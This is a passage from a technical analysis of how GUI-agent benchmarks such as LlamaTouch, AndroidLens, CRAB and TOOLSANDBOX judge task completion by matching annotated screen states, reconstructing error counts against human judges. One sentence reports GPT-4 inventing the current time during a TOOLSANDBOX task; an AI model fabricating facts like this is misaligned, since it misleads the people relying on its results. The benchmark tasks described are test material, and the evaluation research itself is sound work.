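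WebCanvas and LlamaTouch both have roughly one mark for every two recorded steps. WebCanvas has 2,439 key nodes for 4,550 steps in its 542 tasks, and LlamaTouch has 1,379 essential states for about 2,800 actions. Annotators put the marks mostly on the final screen in LlamaTouch, but throughout the task in WebCanvas.

Both teams also changed or removed tasks to make annotation possible. Pan and colleagues dropped 142 tasks and rewrote 51 instructions to make them clearer. This makes the remaining checks more reliable but the dataset less representative. Real users give vague instructions, and an agent's success rate on the 542 remaining tasks doesn't show how it would handle vague ones.

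### Apps without a readable view hierarchy

LlamaTouch's numbered boxes and most of its keywords depend on the view hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues could not read the view hierarchy of apps that display their content through WebView, a component that shows web pages inside an app. They considered this a minor limitation because few apps work that way.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroidLens*, found that the problem is more common. Their benchmark has 571 long tasks in 74 apps, and they report that many of the commercial apps don't permit access to the layout. The two teams may disagree because they tested different apps. About 70 per cent of the AndroidLens tasks are in Chinese, and they involve large apps such as WeChat, Alipay and Taobao. The lack of layout access is a serious limitation for a tester who wants to cover those apps.

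Cao and colleagues therefore describe each state without relying on the view hierarchy. Annotators divide a task into parts that can be verified separately, and record the last page of each part as a milestone, together with its key elements. Each milestone has a short description, a reference screenshot, and the key element's position, status and text as read from the image. For example, the milestone for opening Google Chrome and searching for "panda" records the element's position, the text "panda" and the status "selected".

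This format contains much of the information in a LlamaTouch annotation but has no exact matching rule, so a language model has to compare the milestone with the agent's screenshots. The model uses the reference screenshot only as a guide, since the same page can look different on another phone or in another version of the app. The description also lets annotators state a goal that no single element on the screen expresses.

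Annotators for AndroidLens choose elements that are closely related to the task and unlikely to change when the page does. They also record whether the order of the milestones matters, which LlamaTouch has no way to mark. For example, an agent must check a schedule before telling someone about it, but it can filter products by price and by brand in either order.

A tester who builds the website can avoid most of this manual work. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* introduces WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 task instances on websites that log each meaningful change of state in the background while the agent uses the interface. Nobody then has to mark elements on a recorded run. Commercial apps and websites don't give outside testers such a log, so those testers still have to work out the state from the screen.

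## Matching a recorded run against the annotated states

Once the agent has stopped, a program compares the execution trace with the annotated states. Let x1, …, xT be the screens in the trace, in order. Each x stands for everything the testbed saved at that step. Let e1, …, eK be the essential states in their annotated order. Under the rule that Zhang and colleagues use for LlamaTouch, the run passes if the trace has positions

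t1 ≤ t2 ≤ … ≤ tK

such that, for every k from 1 to K, state ek matches the screen at position tk. The agent may visit any number of other screens in between. This resembles the subsequence rule for actions, except that one screen can match several states, which is why the formula has ≤ and not <. Most LlamaTouch tasks depend on this, because all their states are on one screen.

### Why the earliest match is enough

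Several screens may match e1, and a different choice for e1 leaves different screens for e2. The program still doesn't have to try the combinations. It can take the earliest match each time:

```
k = 1
for t = 1 to T:
    while k ≤ K and matches(e[k], x[t]):
        k = k + 1
if k > K: pass
else: fail
```

Suppose the trace contains a full set of matches, at positions t1 to tK. The program finds its first match for e1 at some position g1, which can't be later than t1. It then looks for e2 from g1 onwards. Since t2 is not earlier than g1, the program finds e2 at t2 or sooner. The same argument applies to every later state, so the program finds a full set whenever one exists. Each comparison moves the program to the next state or the next screen, so it needs at most T + K comparisons, or 23 for a run of 20 screens with three states.

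When the annotator has marked several elements on one screen, the program should treat them as a single state, which matches when every mark matches on the same screen of the agent's run. In the Best Buy task, for example, the empty-cart message and the cart's address have to be on the screen at the same time.

LlamaTouch probably works this way, since Zhang and colleagues describe comparing elements within a pair of matched screens. But they also write that an exact match fails if no matching element is found "on available screens", which could mean that the marks can match on different screens.

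### Finding the page, then the elements

LlamaTouch compares a screen with an annotated state in two steps. It first checks whether the agent's screen shows the same page as the annotator's, and only then checks for the marked elements. Without the first step, a mark on a "Done" button could match a "Done" button anywhere in the app.

LlamaTouch recognises the page by its activity name or, where several pages share one, by the content of the screen. To compare the content of two screens, it reduces each view hierarchy to a simple HTML text that keeps the type of every element. A language model then turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares the two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity:

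cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. LlamaTouch treats two screens as the same page when the similarity is above 0.85, meaning an angle below about 32 degrees. Zhang and colleagues report no results for other thresholds, so it isn't clear how much the verdicts depend on this one.

On a matching page, the program checks an exact-match mark by searching the view hierarchy for an element whose attributes all equal those of the marked element. For a fuzzy text match, it compares the embedding of the marked text with those of the texts on the agent's screen. Fuzzy matching suits search terms better than amounts, because "$60 a day" and "$80 a day" are close enough in meaning that it could accept one for the other.

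A required tap matches only if the element the agent tapped has the same XPath as in the recording. If a banner moves a button to another place in the tree, a correct tap may no longer match. If a list's contents have changed, a tap on the wrong item can match because that item is in the recorded position. The program checks installed apps only at the last step.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the check with parts of it switched off. The full check passed 8.67 per cent of the agents' runs, but without any exact matching it passed 86.77 per cent. Most of those passes are meaningless, because at least 421 of the 496 tasks have no fuzzy marks. Switching off exact matching leaves those tasks with no states to look for, and the program above passes every run when K is 0.

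Restoring only the activity matches brought the pass rate down to 23.21 per cent. Some of these runs again passed only because there was nothing to check, as 54 tasks, or 11 per cent, have no activity mark. But roughly 12 per cent of all runs passed on tasks with an activity mark, more than passed the full check on all tasks. So some agents reached the right page without producing the right content on it. Restoring only the exact element matches gave a pass rate of 15.86 per cent, but the 78 tasks without such a mark could account for nearly all of these passes.

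Switching off fuzzy matching raised the pass rate from 8.67 to 10.54 per cent. Although a fuzzy mark is more lenient than an exact one, it is still a requirement, so removing it can only let more runs pass.

### The cart task on two invented runs

Both of these invented runs start with two items in the Best Buy cart. The mark `exact<27>` requires the address "bestbuy.com/cart", and `exact<13>` requires the text "Your cart is empty". The "Same activity" column shows whether the agent is in the browser, as the annotator was. In the first run, the agent empties the cart.

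| Screen | Address field | Cart text | Same activity | `exact<27>` | `exact<13>` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (phone's home screen) | none | no | not compared | not compared |
| 2 | bestbuy.com | none | yes | no | no |
| 3 | bestbuy.com/cart | 2 items | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | bestbuy.com/cart | 1 item | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | bestbuy.com/cart | Your cart is empty | yes | yes | yes |

Both marks match on screen 5, so the run passes. In the second run, the agent opens another shop's cart by mistake, finds it empty, goes to Best Buy and stops after removing one of the two items.

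| Screen | Address field | Cart text | Same activity | `exact<27>` | `exact<13>` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (phone's home screen) | none | no | not compared | not compared |
| 2 | shop.example/cart | Your cart is empty | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | bestbuy.com | none | yes | no | no |
| 4 | bestbuy.com/cart | 2 items | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | bestbuy.com/cart | 1 item | yes | yes | no |

No screen has both marks, so the run correctly fails. If the program looked for the marks separately, the verdict would depend on the order in which the annotator listed them, even though both come from the same screen. With `exact<13>` first, the program would find the empty cart on screen 2 and the Best Buy address on screen 4, and would pass an agent that left an item in the cart. With `exact<27>` first, it would find the address on screen 4 but no empty cart after that, and the run would fail.

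Recognising the page by comparing whole screens, instead of by activity, would be stricter but could mark a correct run as failed. For example, if the empty-cart page also listed recommended products that differed from those in the recording, the similarity could fall below 0.85 even though the agent had finished the task.

### What the rule accepts and rejects

Judging from its published description, LlamaTouch's rule would give wrong verdicts in some cases, though the released evaluator may handle some of these differently.

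A state still counts after the agent has undone it, so a run passes even if the agent empties the cart and then restores the items. A tester could require the last annotated state to match the last screen by adding tK = T, but this would also fail an agent that emptied the cart and then went back to the phone's home screen.

A better rule would require the Best Buy cart to be empty on the last screen that shows it. This rule would still miss an item that the agent later adds from a product page without reopening the cart.

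A run can still pass the fixed-order check if the agent set the filters in a different order. If Expedia's results page shows all three car-rental filters together, the last screen matches all three states at once, whatever order the agent set them in. The order matters when the evidence for each state disappears. If each filter has its own page, for example, and the annotator marked the tap on "Apply" on each one, the check accepts only one of the six possible orders. The released program might not enforce the order, because Zhang and colleagues' only stated requirement in their notes on the code is that the trace must cover all the states.

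*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list with a graph. Its 120 tasks run on an Android phone, an Ubuntu desktop or both. Each node of the graph is a checkpoint, a condition on the state of the device, and an arrow from one checkpoint to another means that the program tests the second only after confirming the first. After every action, the program tests all the checkpoints whose prerequisites are complete. The arrows can't form a loop, because no checkpoint in the loop could be tested first.

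A list is a graph in which the arrows form a single chain, while a graph without arrows accepts any order. For the Expedia filters, the annotator would leave out the arrows between them. Annotators also have to decide whether each pair of states needs an arrow. A correct run can fail if they add an unnecessary arrow, and a run that did things in the wrong order can pass if they omit a necessary one. Cao and colleagues use a simpler version in AndroidLens. For ordered milestones, they resume the search after the last completed step, and they judge unordered ones as a group.

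*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) uses the same kind of graph for agents that call software functions instead of operating a screen. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The agent must switch on the service and look up the contact, in either order, before sending the message. The last milestone is reached when the phone's message database contains a message with the right phone number and roughly the right text.

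Each of these milestones gets a similarity score from 0 to 1 with every turn of the conversation, whereas LlamaTouch records only a match or no match. The program can't simply take the earliest match, because an early turn may score 0.6 against a milestone and a later one 1. It has to search for the assignment of turns to milestones that has the highest average score and follows the order given by the arrows.

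Lu and colleagues also define "minefields", which are events that must not happen during a run. If a run has any similarity to a minefield, its whole score becomes 0. In one test, the agent had no way to find out the current time, so the annotators defined a minefield as any call to a function that computes time differences. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the function and scored 0.

A minefield, meaning a state the run must not reach, could catch some side effects that a list of required states misses, such as a tap that adds an extended warranty to an order. LlamaTouch's `exclude` keyword is weaker because it only requires an element to be absent from a matching screen. But minefields need a precise similarity measure. Text embeddings rarely give two texts about shopping a cosine similarity of exactly 0, so a rule that requires zero similarity to a minefield would fail almost every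 run.

Even with a graph, the agent has to complete every checkpoint, so it can't replace one route with another, such as viewing all the mice instead of sorting them by price. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes sub-goals with conditional branches, which let an agent earn the full score through any valid path. The branches are meant for tasks where the right steps depend on the state of the app or the user's account.

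Exact matching can also fail because of an attribute irrelevant to the task, such as whether an element is selected. If the browser's address field was selected when the annotator recorded the cart page but not in the agent's run, `exact<27>` fails even though the address is the same. Ignoring this attribute for all elements wouldn't work, because a task may depend on whether a switch or tab is selected. The annotator would have to choose the relevant attributes for each mark. WebCanvas lets annotators do this to some extent, since each of its key nodes checks only an address, a path or a value.

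### When two screens are the same page

Website testers faced the problem of recognising a page long before GUI agents did. They use crawlers, programs that explore a site automatically and have to detect whether they have already visited a page. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (2021) calls two pages functional near-duplicates if the changes between them do not alter the overall functionality of either. A crawler that doesn't recognise near-duplicates may never stop. For example, it can add an item to a list, treat the longer list as a new page, and add another item there.

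*Neural Embeddings for Web Testing* (2023) distinguishes near-duplicates that differ only visually, those that share a template but contain different data, and those with extra elements that add no new function. Different data can easily mislead a text comparison. For example, the product pages for a mouse and a kettle share little text, although a shopper can do the same things on both. The paper proposes learning similarity from examples instead of tuning a threshold by hand. *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* concludes that comparing whole pages using a threshold cannot produce the best possible model of a web app.

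A completion check can't adopt the crawler's definition of a near-duplicate. A crawler treats a cart with one item and a cart with two as near-duplicates, but if the task is to remove one item, that difference shows whether the agent succeeded. This is a good reason for LlamaTouch to match in two steps, ignoring the data when it looks for the page and then examining the data in the marked elements. A lenient threshold for the page also seems better when the marked elements are distinctive, because the element check will usually reject a wrongly accepted page, but no later step can recover a wrongly rejected one. A lenient threshold is riskier in the 31 tasks where the whole screen is one of the marks.

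A similarity threshold can separate pages only if any two screens of the same page are more alike than any two screens of different pages. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, show that this often isn't so. In a maps app, the page for setting up directions looks much like the page that shows the route, but the user does different things on them. Pages where the user can buy an item may also look quite different from each other.

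GUITAR groups screens by what the user can do on them. Its function φ(x, a, g) → s takes a screen x, the action a and the goal g, and returns a functional state s. Two screens belong to the same state if they support the same operation towards the same goal and have the same place in the workflow. To find out where agents fail, GUITAR combines many runs in the same app into one graph of these states.

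A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, builds the graph. It describes each screenshot, then uses the descriptions and the actions to turn each run into a chain of states. It then merges the chains into a single graph, rewrites each chain with the graph's state names, and assigns every screenshot to one of the graph's states.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested this on recorded runs from three Android apps and three websites. In the maps app, only 41.2 per cent of the screenshot pairs that GUITAR put in the same state had an image similarity above 0.70. If the grouping is right, a threshold of 0.70 would have separated most of the pairs that belong together. This test compared images, so it doesn't show how well LlamaTouch's text comparison would have done at 0.85.

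The paper also compares GUITAR with two similarity-based methods. One uses the text of the actions and image hashes, which are short codes that are similar for images that look alike. The other, from a system called PageAgent, uses a vision-language model to merge similar pages. With good groups, actions on the same transition between states should be more alike than actions on different transitions. The average gap in similarity was about 24 percentage points for GUITAR, 10 for image hashes and 11 for PageAgent.

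This is a large advantage, but the measure favours GUITAR because GUITAR uses the actions to form the groups. The advantage also comes mostly from the three apps and the travel site Booking. Image hashes had a slightly larger gap than GUITAR on the car-sales site Carmax, as did PageAgent on the travel site Kayak.

The automatic grouping also makes many mistakes in some apps. When annotators reviewed the state assigned to each screenshot, they changed none of the assignments for CNN and 5.1 per cent for the recipe app Kitchen Stories, but 25.3 per cent for the maps app and 20.8 to 23.7 per cent for the three websites. These errors matter less for GUITAR's own purpose, because it adds up failures over many runs. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues deliberately corrupted 10 per cent of the labels, the ranking of the states by failures hardly changed. In a completion check, however, a single wrong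 label can reverse the verdict on a run. If a task in the maps app required reaching two pages, and a quarter of the labels were wrong independently, the program would label both pages correctly in only about 56 per cent of runs.

Another difficulty is that GUITAR's φ uses the agent's next action when it assigns a screen to a state. If an agent reaches the right page and then taps the wrong button, φ could assign that screen to a different state. In a completion check, a later action should not change whether the agent reached an earlier state. The tester would therefore have to leave the next action out of φ and judge each screen by the operations it allows.

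With that change, grouping by function could replace the 0.85 threshold as a way to recognise the page, though it would require many calls to a vision-language model. Two product pages in the same shop let the user do the same things, so GUITAR may treat them as one state. The program would therefore still have to compare elements to check that the agent had opened the page for the right product.

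## How often state matching agrees with human judges

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared LlamaTouch's verdicts with human judges' verdicts. They ran four agents on the 496 tasks in LlamaTouch's dataset, mostly on an Android emulator, and used a Google Pixel 5 for apps such as Snapchat that would not run on the emulator. Two of the agents, Auto-UI and CoCo-Agent, use models trained on recordings of phone tasks. The other two rely on general-purpose models: AutoDroid sends GPT-4 a text version of each screen, and AppAgent sends GPT-4V screenshots.

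Human judges then reviewed the execution traces. They were told to consider how the app's state changed over the whole run as well as the individual actions. They judged that AutoDroid had finished 14.02 per cent of its tasks, AppAgent 6.67 per cent, CoCo-Agent 2.03 per cent and Auto-UI 1.82 per cent. The experiment therefore has only 121 finished runs.

Step-by-step action matching recognised none of the 121 finished runs. The subsequence rule, which tolerates extra actions, recognised only one, out of AppAgent's 33, which is an average of 0.76 per cent across the four agents. State matching recognised 78.91 per cent on average, ranging from 70.00 per cent for CoCo-Agent to 93.94 per cent for AppAgent.

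### Accuracy when few runs succeed

The three checks had almost the same overall accuracy, which is the share of runs on which a check and the human judges gave the same verdict. Accuracy averaged 93.86 per cent for step-by-step matching, 93.81 per cent for the subsequence rule and 94.93 per cent for state matching.

Step-by-step matching marked every run as failed, so it was right about every unfinished run and wrong about every finished one. Its accuracy, 93.86 per cent, is therefore 100 per cent minus the agents' success rate of 6.14 per cent. Marking every run as failed without reading the trace would give the same score. The subsequence rule scored slightly lower because it passed three runs, two of them unfinished.

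For two of the four agents, state matching was less accurate than marking every run as failed. It scored 96.57 per cent on Auto-UI's runs, compared with 98.18 for step-by-step matching, and 96.34 per cent on CoCo-Agent's, compared with 97.97. These agents finished so few tasks that recognising the finished ones could add little accuracy, and state matching lost more by passing some unfinished runs.

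Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as an 80 per cent success rate in detecting completed tasks. This figure is the check's recall, the share of finished runs that it passes. Its precision, the share of passed runs that were finished, was much lower.

### The error counts

Zhang and colleagues publish percentages rather than error counts, but the percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the counts. For Auto-UI, the 9 finished runs make up 1.82 per cent of the total, so there were 495 runs. The check passed 22 runs (4.44 per cent), including 7 of the 9 finished ones (77.78 per cent), so it produced 15 false positives and 2 false negatives. Those 17 errors give an accuracy of 96.57 per cent, the same as the published figure. The other agents' counts also reproduce the published accuracies.

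| Agent | Runs | Finished | Passed | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-UI | 495 | 9 | 22 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| AutoDroid | 492 | 69 | 73 | 51 | 22 | 18 |
| AppAgent | 495 | 33 | 54 | 31 | 23 | 2 |
| CoCo-Agent | 492 | 10 | 22 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| All | 1,974 | 121 | 171 | 96 | 75 | 25 |

Over all the runs, precision was 96/171, or 56 per cent, and recall was 96/121, or 79 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of unfinished runs that the check passed, was 75/1,853, or about 4 per cent. Even this low rate produced nearly as many wrong passes as right ones, because there were fifteen times as many unfinished runs as finished ones. A pass in this experiment was therefore weak evidence that the agent had finished, but a fail was strong evidence that it had not, since only 25 of the 1,803 runs that failed the check, or 1.4 per cent, were finished.

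State matching gave an average pass rate of 8.67 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues describe as closely aligned with the 6.14 per cent from human validation. But the two rates can be similar even when many individual verdicts are wrong. AutoDroid's rates, 14.84 per cent from state matching and 14.02 per cent from human validation, are the closest only because 18 false negatives nearly cancel out 22 false positives.

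The check ranked the four agents in the same order as the judges but showed smaller gaps between them. AutoDroid finished more than twice as many tasks as AppAgent according to the judges, but only about a third more according to the check.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, shows the advantage of state matching more clearly than accuracy does. It is 0 for step-by-step matching and about 0.63 for state matching, where 1 is perfect agreement. The recall figure is given to two decimal places but is less certain than that. With 121 finished runs, its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 71 to 86 per cent, and the true uncertainty is larger because the four agents attempted the same tasks.

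### Which marks caused the errors

The ablation, in which Zhang and colleagues switched off some kinds of marks and ran the check again, helps to locate these errors. For each version they report the pass rate and the accuracy. Let P be the number of passes, E the number of wrong verdicts and S the number of finished runs, which is always 121. Then the number of true positives is

TP = (P − E + S) / 2

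because P counts true and false positives, E counts false positives and false negatives, and S counts true positives and false negatives. The counts in the table are again reconstructions from the published percentages.

| Marks in use | Passes | Of these, finished | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 96 | 94.93 |
| Fuzzy only | 1,713 | 116 | 18.85 |
| Fuzzy and activity | 458 | 108 | 81.60 |
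| Fuzzy and exact elements | 313 | 100 | 88.15 |
| Fuzzy and actions | 1,710 | 116 | 19.01 |
| Fuzzy and installed apps | 1,686 | 116 | 20.22 |
| Exact only | 208 | 98 | 93.26 |
| Exact and whole-screen fuzzy | 202 | 96 | 93.36 |
| Exact and text fuzzy | 177 | 98 | 94.83 |

Most of the runs passed automatically because their tasks had no marks left to check. Since 94 per cent of runs were unfinished, passing nearly every run lowered accuracy to 18.85 per cent. The fall therefore does not mean that fuzzy matching gives wrong answers four times out of five.

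Exact marks caused most of the false negatives. The full check failed 25 finished runs. Of these, 20 would have passed without the exact marks, 2 would have passed without the fuzzy marks, and 3 failed on both kinds. Among the 20, 16 failed on exact element marks and 8 on activity marks, including a few that failed on both. The activity errors are more surprising because the activity is only meant to show that the agent is on the right page. These agents presumably finished the task on a page that the annotator had not used.

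Fuzzy marks appear more useful in the counts of rejected runs than in overall accuracy. Adding them to the exact marks raised accuracy by less than two points, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they bring no notable improvement, because the agents could complete few of the tasks that have them. But fuzzy marks rejected 37 runs that would otherwise have passed, 35 of them unfinished, which reduced false positives from 110 to 75. All 31 runs rejected by the text marks were unfinished, while 2 of the 6 rejected by the whole-screen marks were finished. These numbers are too small to establish that comparing whole screens is less reliable, but that would be unsurprising, since much of a screen has nothing to do with the task.

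The ablation also helps explain the full check's 75 false positives, which could come from loose text matching or from insufficient lists of states. At least 421 tasks have no fuzzy mark, so runs on them pass the fuzzy-only version automatically and account for at least 1,674 of its 1,713 passes. At most 39 runs therefore met the fuzzy marks on the remaining tasks, so at least 36 of the false positives came from tasks with only exact marks. In those runs, unless the human judge was wrong, the agent reached every annotated state without finishing the task. Either the annotator left out a necessary condition or the agent later undid its work.

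The program may not have enforced most of the tap marks when Zhang and colleagues added the action marks to the fuzzy ones. Only 3 more runs failed, which they attribute to the small number of tasks with action marks. But 93 tasks require a tap on a specific element, and at least 18 of those have no fuzzy mark, so at least 60 runs should have depended on the tap alone. Agents that finished 6 per cent of their tasks are unlikely to have tapped the right element in nearly all of those runs.

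### What the errors do to a benchmark score

A benchmark usually reports a single number, the share of runs that pass. If p is the true success rate and the error rates stay as they were in the experiment, the reported rate is

0.793p + 0.040(1 − p) ≈ 0.040 + 0.753p

The first term is the finished runs that the check correctly passes, and the second is the unfinished runs that it passes by mistake. The two errors cancel when p is about 16 per cent. The check understates success when p is higher and overstates it when p is lower, because unfinished runs are then so common that the small share it wrongly passes outnumbers the finished runs it misses.

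| True success rate (%) | Reported rate (%) | Passes that were finished (%) | Fails that were finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 56 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 79 | 4 |
| 30 | 27 | 89 | 8 |
| 50 | 42 | 95 | 18 |
| 70 | 57 | 98 | 33 |
| 92 | 73 | over 99 | 71 |

As agents improve, a pass becomes more likely to be correct and a fail more likely to be wrong. An agent that finished every task would score only 79 per cent. State matching also shrinks the differences between agents by a quarter, so a true lead of ten points appears as seven and a half.

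Current agents are in the lower half of this table. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 92.2 per cent on 409 tasks in 104 real phone apps, as judged by a model. On AndroidWorld, *Coati* (2026) reports an average of 86.5 per cent for its agent, and *AndroidFlux* (2026) measured several other agents at 61 to 82 per cent. These tasks differ from LlamaTouch's, so the rates don't predict how the same agents would do on it. But if an agent finished 92 per cent of LlamaTouch's tasks, and the check's error rates were unchanged, about seven in ten of the agent's recorded failures would be runs in which it had finished the task. Developers who studied those failures to improve the agent would spend most of their time on the check's errors.

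The error rates would probably be different for stronger agents. The false positive rate was already higher for the better agents, at 5.1 per cent for AutoDroid and AppAgent together and 3.1 per cent for Auto-UI and CoCo-Agent. Weak agents often fail far from the goal, so even a lenient check rejects them, while stronger agents are more likely to miss a single condition that the annotator may also have missed. This has a limited effect on the overall score because a strong agent leaves few tasks unfinished. Even with a false positive rate of 20 per cent, an agent with a true success rate of 70 per cent would be credited with only 62 per cent.

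Recall matters much more at that level, but it's harder to predict whether it would rise or fall. The finished runs in the experiment came disproportionately from short tasks. By LlamaTouch's count, AutoDroid completed 27.00 per cent of tasks with up to four steps but 7.32 per cent of those with more than eight. Longer tasks usually allow more routes that an annotator could overlook, which would lower recall. But a capable agent may take the same direct route as the annotator more often, which would raise it. Changes to the apps since 2024 would also affect recall.

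Recall can also differ between agents, which makes even their ranking unreliable. The check recognised 74 per cent of AutoDroid's finished runs and 94 per cent of AppAgent's. With the check's error rates for AutoDroid and AppAgent, two agents that each finished 70 per cent of their tasks would have reported scores of 53 and 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference in recall. It may have little to do with the agents themselves, because they finished different tasks and AppAgent's 33 successes are a small sample.

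A tester can correct for these errors by having people judge a sample of the new agent's passed and failed runs, then estimating recall and the false positive rate from that sample. If r is the reported success rate, the true success rate is approximately (r − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate). Using the 2024 rates for a 2026 agent would make the result look more exact than it is.

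### Audits of other checks

No later study appears to have repeated the LlamaTouch experiment with stronger agents. Several later studies have compared other benchmarks' automatic checks with human judgement, but those checks use different evidence, including written answers, web addresses and stored files.

In the largest comparison, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents using four language models on five web benchmarks. Measured against these labels, the benchmarks' official checks had a precision of 83.8 per cent and a recall of 55.9 per cent. Dividing recall by precision gives about 0.67 passes for each finished run, so the checks reported a third too few successes. The same ratio for LlamaTouch is 1.41, which means it reported 41 per cent too many.

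Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so the higher precision of these web checks doesn't show that they are better than LlamaTouch's. At a true success rate of 30 per cent, LlamaTouch's error rates would give a precision of 89 per cent. The web checks' recall is clearly lower, partly because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. For example, one WebArena task is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence fails because the check accepts only the words "Acadia National Park".

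Lù and colleagues also found that errors in the official check changed the agents' rankings. On WebArena, the experts credited GPT-4o with 42.3 per cent of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL with 33.3, while the official check gave them 25.6 and 29.5. The order reversed because the check missed far more of GPT-4o's successes than of Qwen2.5-VL's.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined only runs marked as failed, 150 of them from five benchmarks. The agent had finished the task in 16 of these runs (10.7 per cent). In another 7, the task itself was broken, for example because a website blocked the agent with a captcha. The check was wrong in 8 of 57 runs from the desktop benchmark OSWorld but in none of the 24 from WorkArena, which looks up records in a business application.

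In LlamaTouch, the corresponding share of runs marked as failed that had actually finished the task is 1.4 per cent, but most of the difference could be because its agents were weak. At LlamaTouch's error rates, the share would reach 10.7 per cent if agents finished about 36 per cent of their tasks. Dong and colleagues didn't sample any runs marked as passed, so their audit can't show how many unfinished runs the benchmarks accepted.

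*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) covers both kinds of error for a revised version of OSWorld. A manual review of every run that the scripts passed found no false positives. Among the runs that the scripts failed, one annotator judged 37 to be finished and another judged 35, with 34 in common. In one, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and two other names. *ScopeAct* (2026) corrected checks that rejected valid results in five AndroidWorld task templates, which changed at most 12 of 348 verdicts for any method.

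These audits found mostly false negatives, whereas LlamaTouch produced three false positives for each false negative. This ratio depends partly on how often the agents succeed, so LlamaTouch is not necessarily more lenient. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 70 per cent, it would produce about twelve false negatives for each false positive.

All these figures treat the human verdict as correct. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label one group of runs, and in 89.3 per cent of them the two annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 of the runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had counted as successes, and an expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one of these, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but a phone screenshot had been counted as correct.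 In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups of people reviewed the same 104 runs, including all those on which two language models had disagreed. One group considered 20.2 per cent of the official verdicts wrong, and the other 13.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people judged each LlamaTouch run or how often the judges agreed with each other. Because the agents finished so few runs, a few errors by the judges could change the results considerably. If the judges were wrong about 1 per cent of runs, that would be about 20 runs, compared with the 121 they counted as finished. If 15 of the 75 apparent false positives were actually finished, the check's precision would be 65 per cent instead of 56.

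## Where changing content makes the checks unreliable

An essential state describes a screen as it was when it was recorded. Apps and websites change afterwards, and much of what they display varies between runs regardless of what the agent does. This dynamic content includes prices, news feeds, pop-ups and redesigned pages.

Only 82 of LlamaTouch's 1,379 essential states are fuzzy, and the others allow no variation. When content changes, a mark that requires an element to be present usually stops matching, so the check reports finished runs as failed. The `exclude` keyword can cause unfinished runs to pass, because an element that a redesign has renamed counts as absent even when it is still on the screen.

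### Prices, feeds and search results

An annotator of the Expedia task might mark the price of the chosen car, say $54 a day, with `exact`. If the same car costs $57 the next day, the check fails a run that stayed within the $60 budget. Marking the chosen product can cause wrong passes as well as wrong failures. Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest wireless mouse, and the annotation names the mouse that was cheapest when it was written. Once another mouse becomes cheaper, the check fails an agent that buys it and passes an agent that buys the mouse named in the annotation.

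Some checks read the expected value during the run instead of storing an answer that could go out of date. *A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 201 tasks in 20 popular Android apps with its own checking function. One task asks how much storage the downloads in the learning app Coursera take up. The function finds the figure in the final screen's interface tree and compares it with the agent's answer. This works when a single page displays the value. If the task were to find the cheapest mouse in a shop, the function would have to search the shop just as the agent does.

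Stored answers can go out of date quickly. *WebFovea* (2026) reports an agent's results on 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, which uses live websites. In 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years versus 20. The paper recommends storing a dated screenshot with every reference answer. This would help a maintainer tell whether the site has changed or the annotator made a mistake, though it wouldn't keep the answer current.

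### Why a similarity threshold can't protect exact values

LlamaTouch handles changing text with fuzzy matching, which accepts two texts if their embeddings are similar enough (above 0.85 in the published experiments). But a small difference in wording can be decisive, and a large one can be irrelevant. Both pairs of texts below and their similarity scores are invented.

| Recorded text | Text in the agent's run | Correct verdict | Similarity |
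|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel Astoria, check in 12 June, 2 guests | Hotel Astoria, check in 13 June, 2 guests | reject | 0.96 |
| Your cart is empty | There is nothing in your basket | accept | 0.78 |

No threshold judges both pairs correctly, because it would have to be above 0.96 to reject the wrong booking date and no higher than 0.78 to accept the shop's reworded message. At 0.75, the check accepts both pairs, so an agent that booked the wrong night passes. At 0.97, it rejects both, so an agent that emptied the cart fails because the shop has changed its wording. At 0.85, it makes both mistakes, passing the wrong booking and failing the emptied cart. A wrong quantity, such as three guests instead of two, causes the same problem.

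A simplified embedding that only records which words a text contains helps to explain the high score of the first pair. If a text has n different words and one of them changes, the cosine similarity is

(n − 1) / n

The hotel text has eight words, so changing the date lowers the similarity to 7/8, or about 0.88. With this measure and a threshold of 0.85, any text of seven words or more passes the check with one wrong word. On a screen with 100 different words, one wrong word lowers the similarity only to 0.99.

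Word counting would give the second pair only about 0.41, because the two messages share just "your" and "is". A trained embedding model does better on this pair because it has learned that "cart" and "basket" appear in similar contexts. But "12 June" and "13 June" also appear in similar contexts, so the same training makes the wrong date harder to detect.

Similarity also may not reflect the size of a numerical error. The method doesn't guarantee that "$60" is closer to "$61" than to "$600", and in a hotel booking, a date that is off by one day is as wrong as one that is off by a month.

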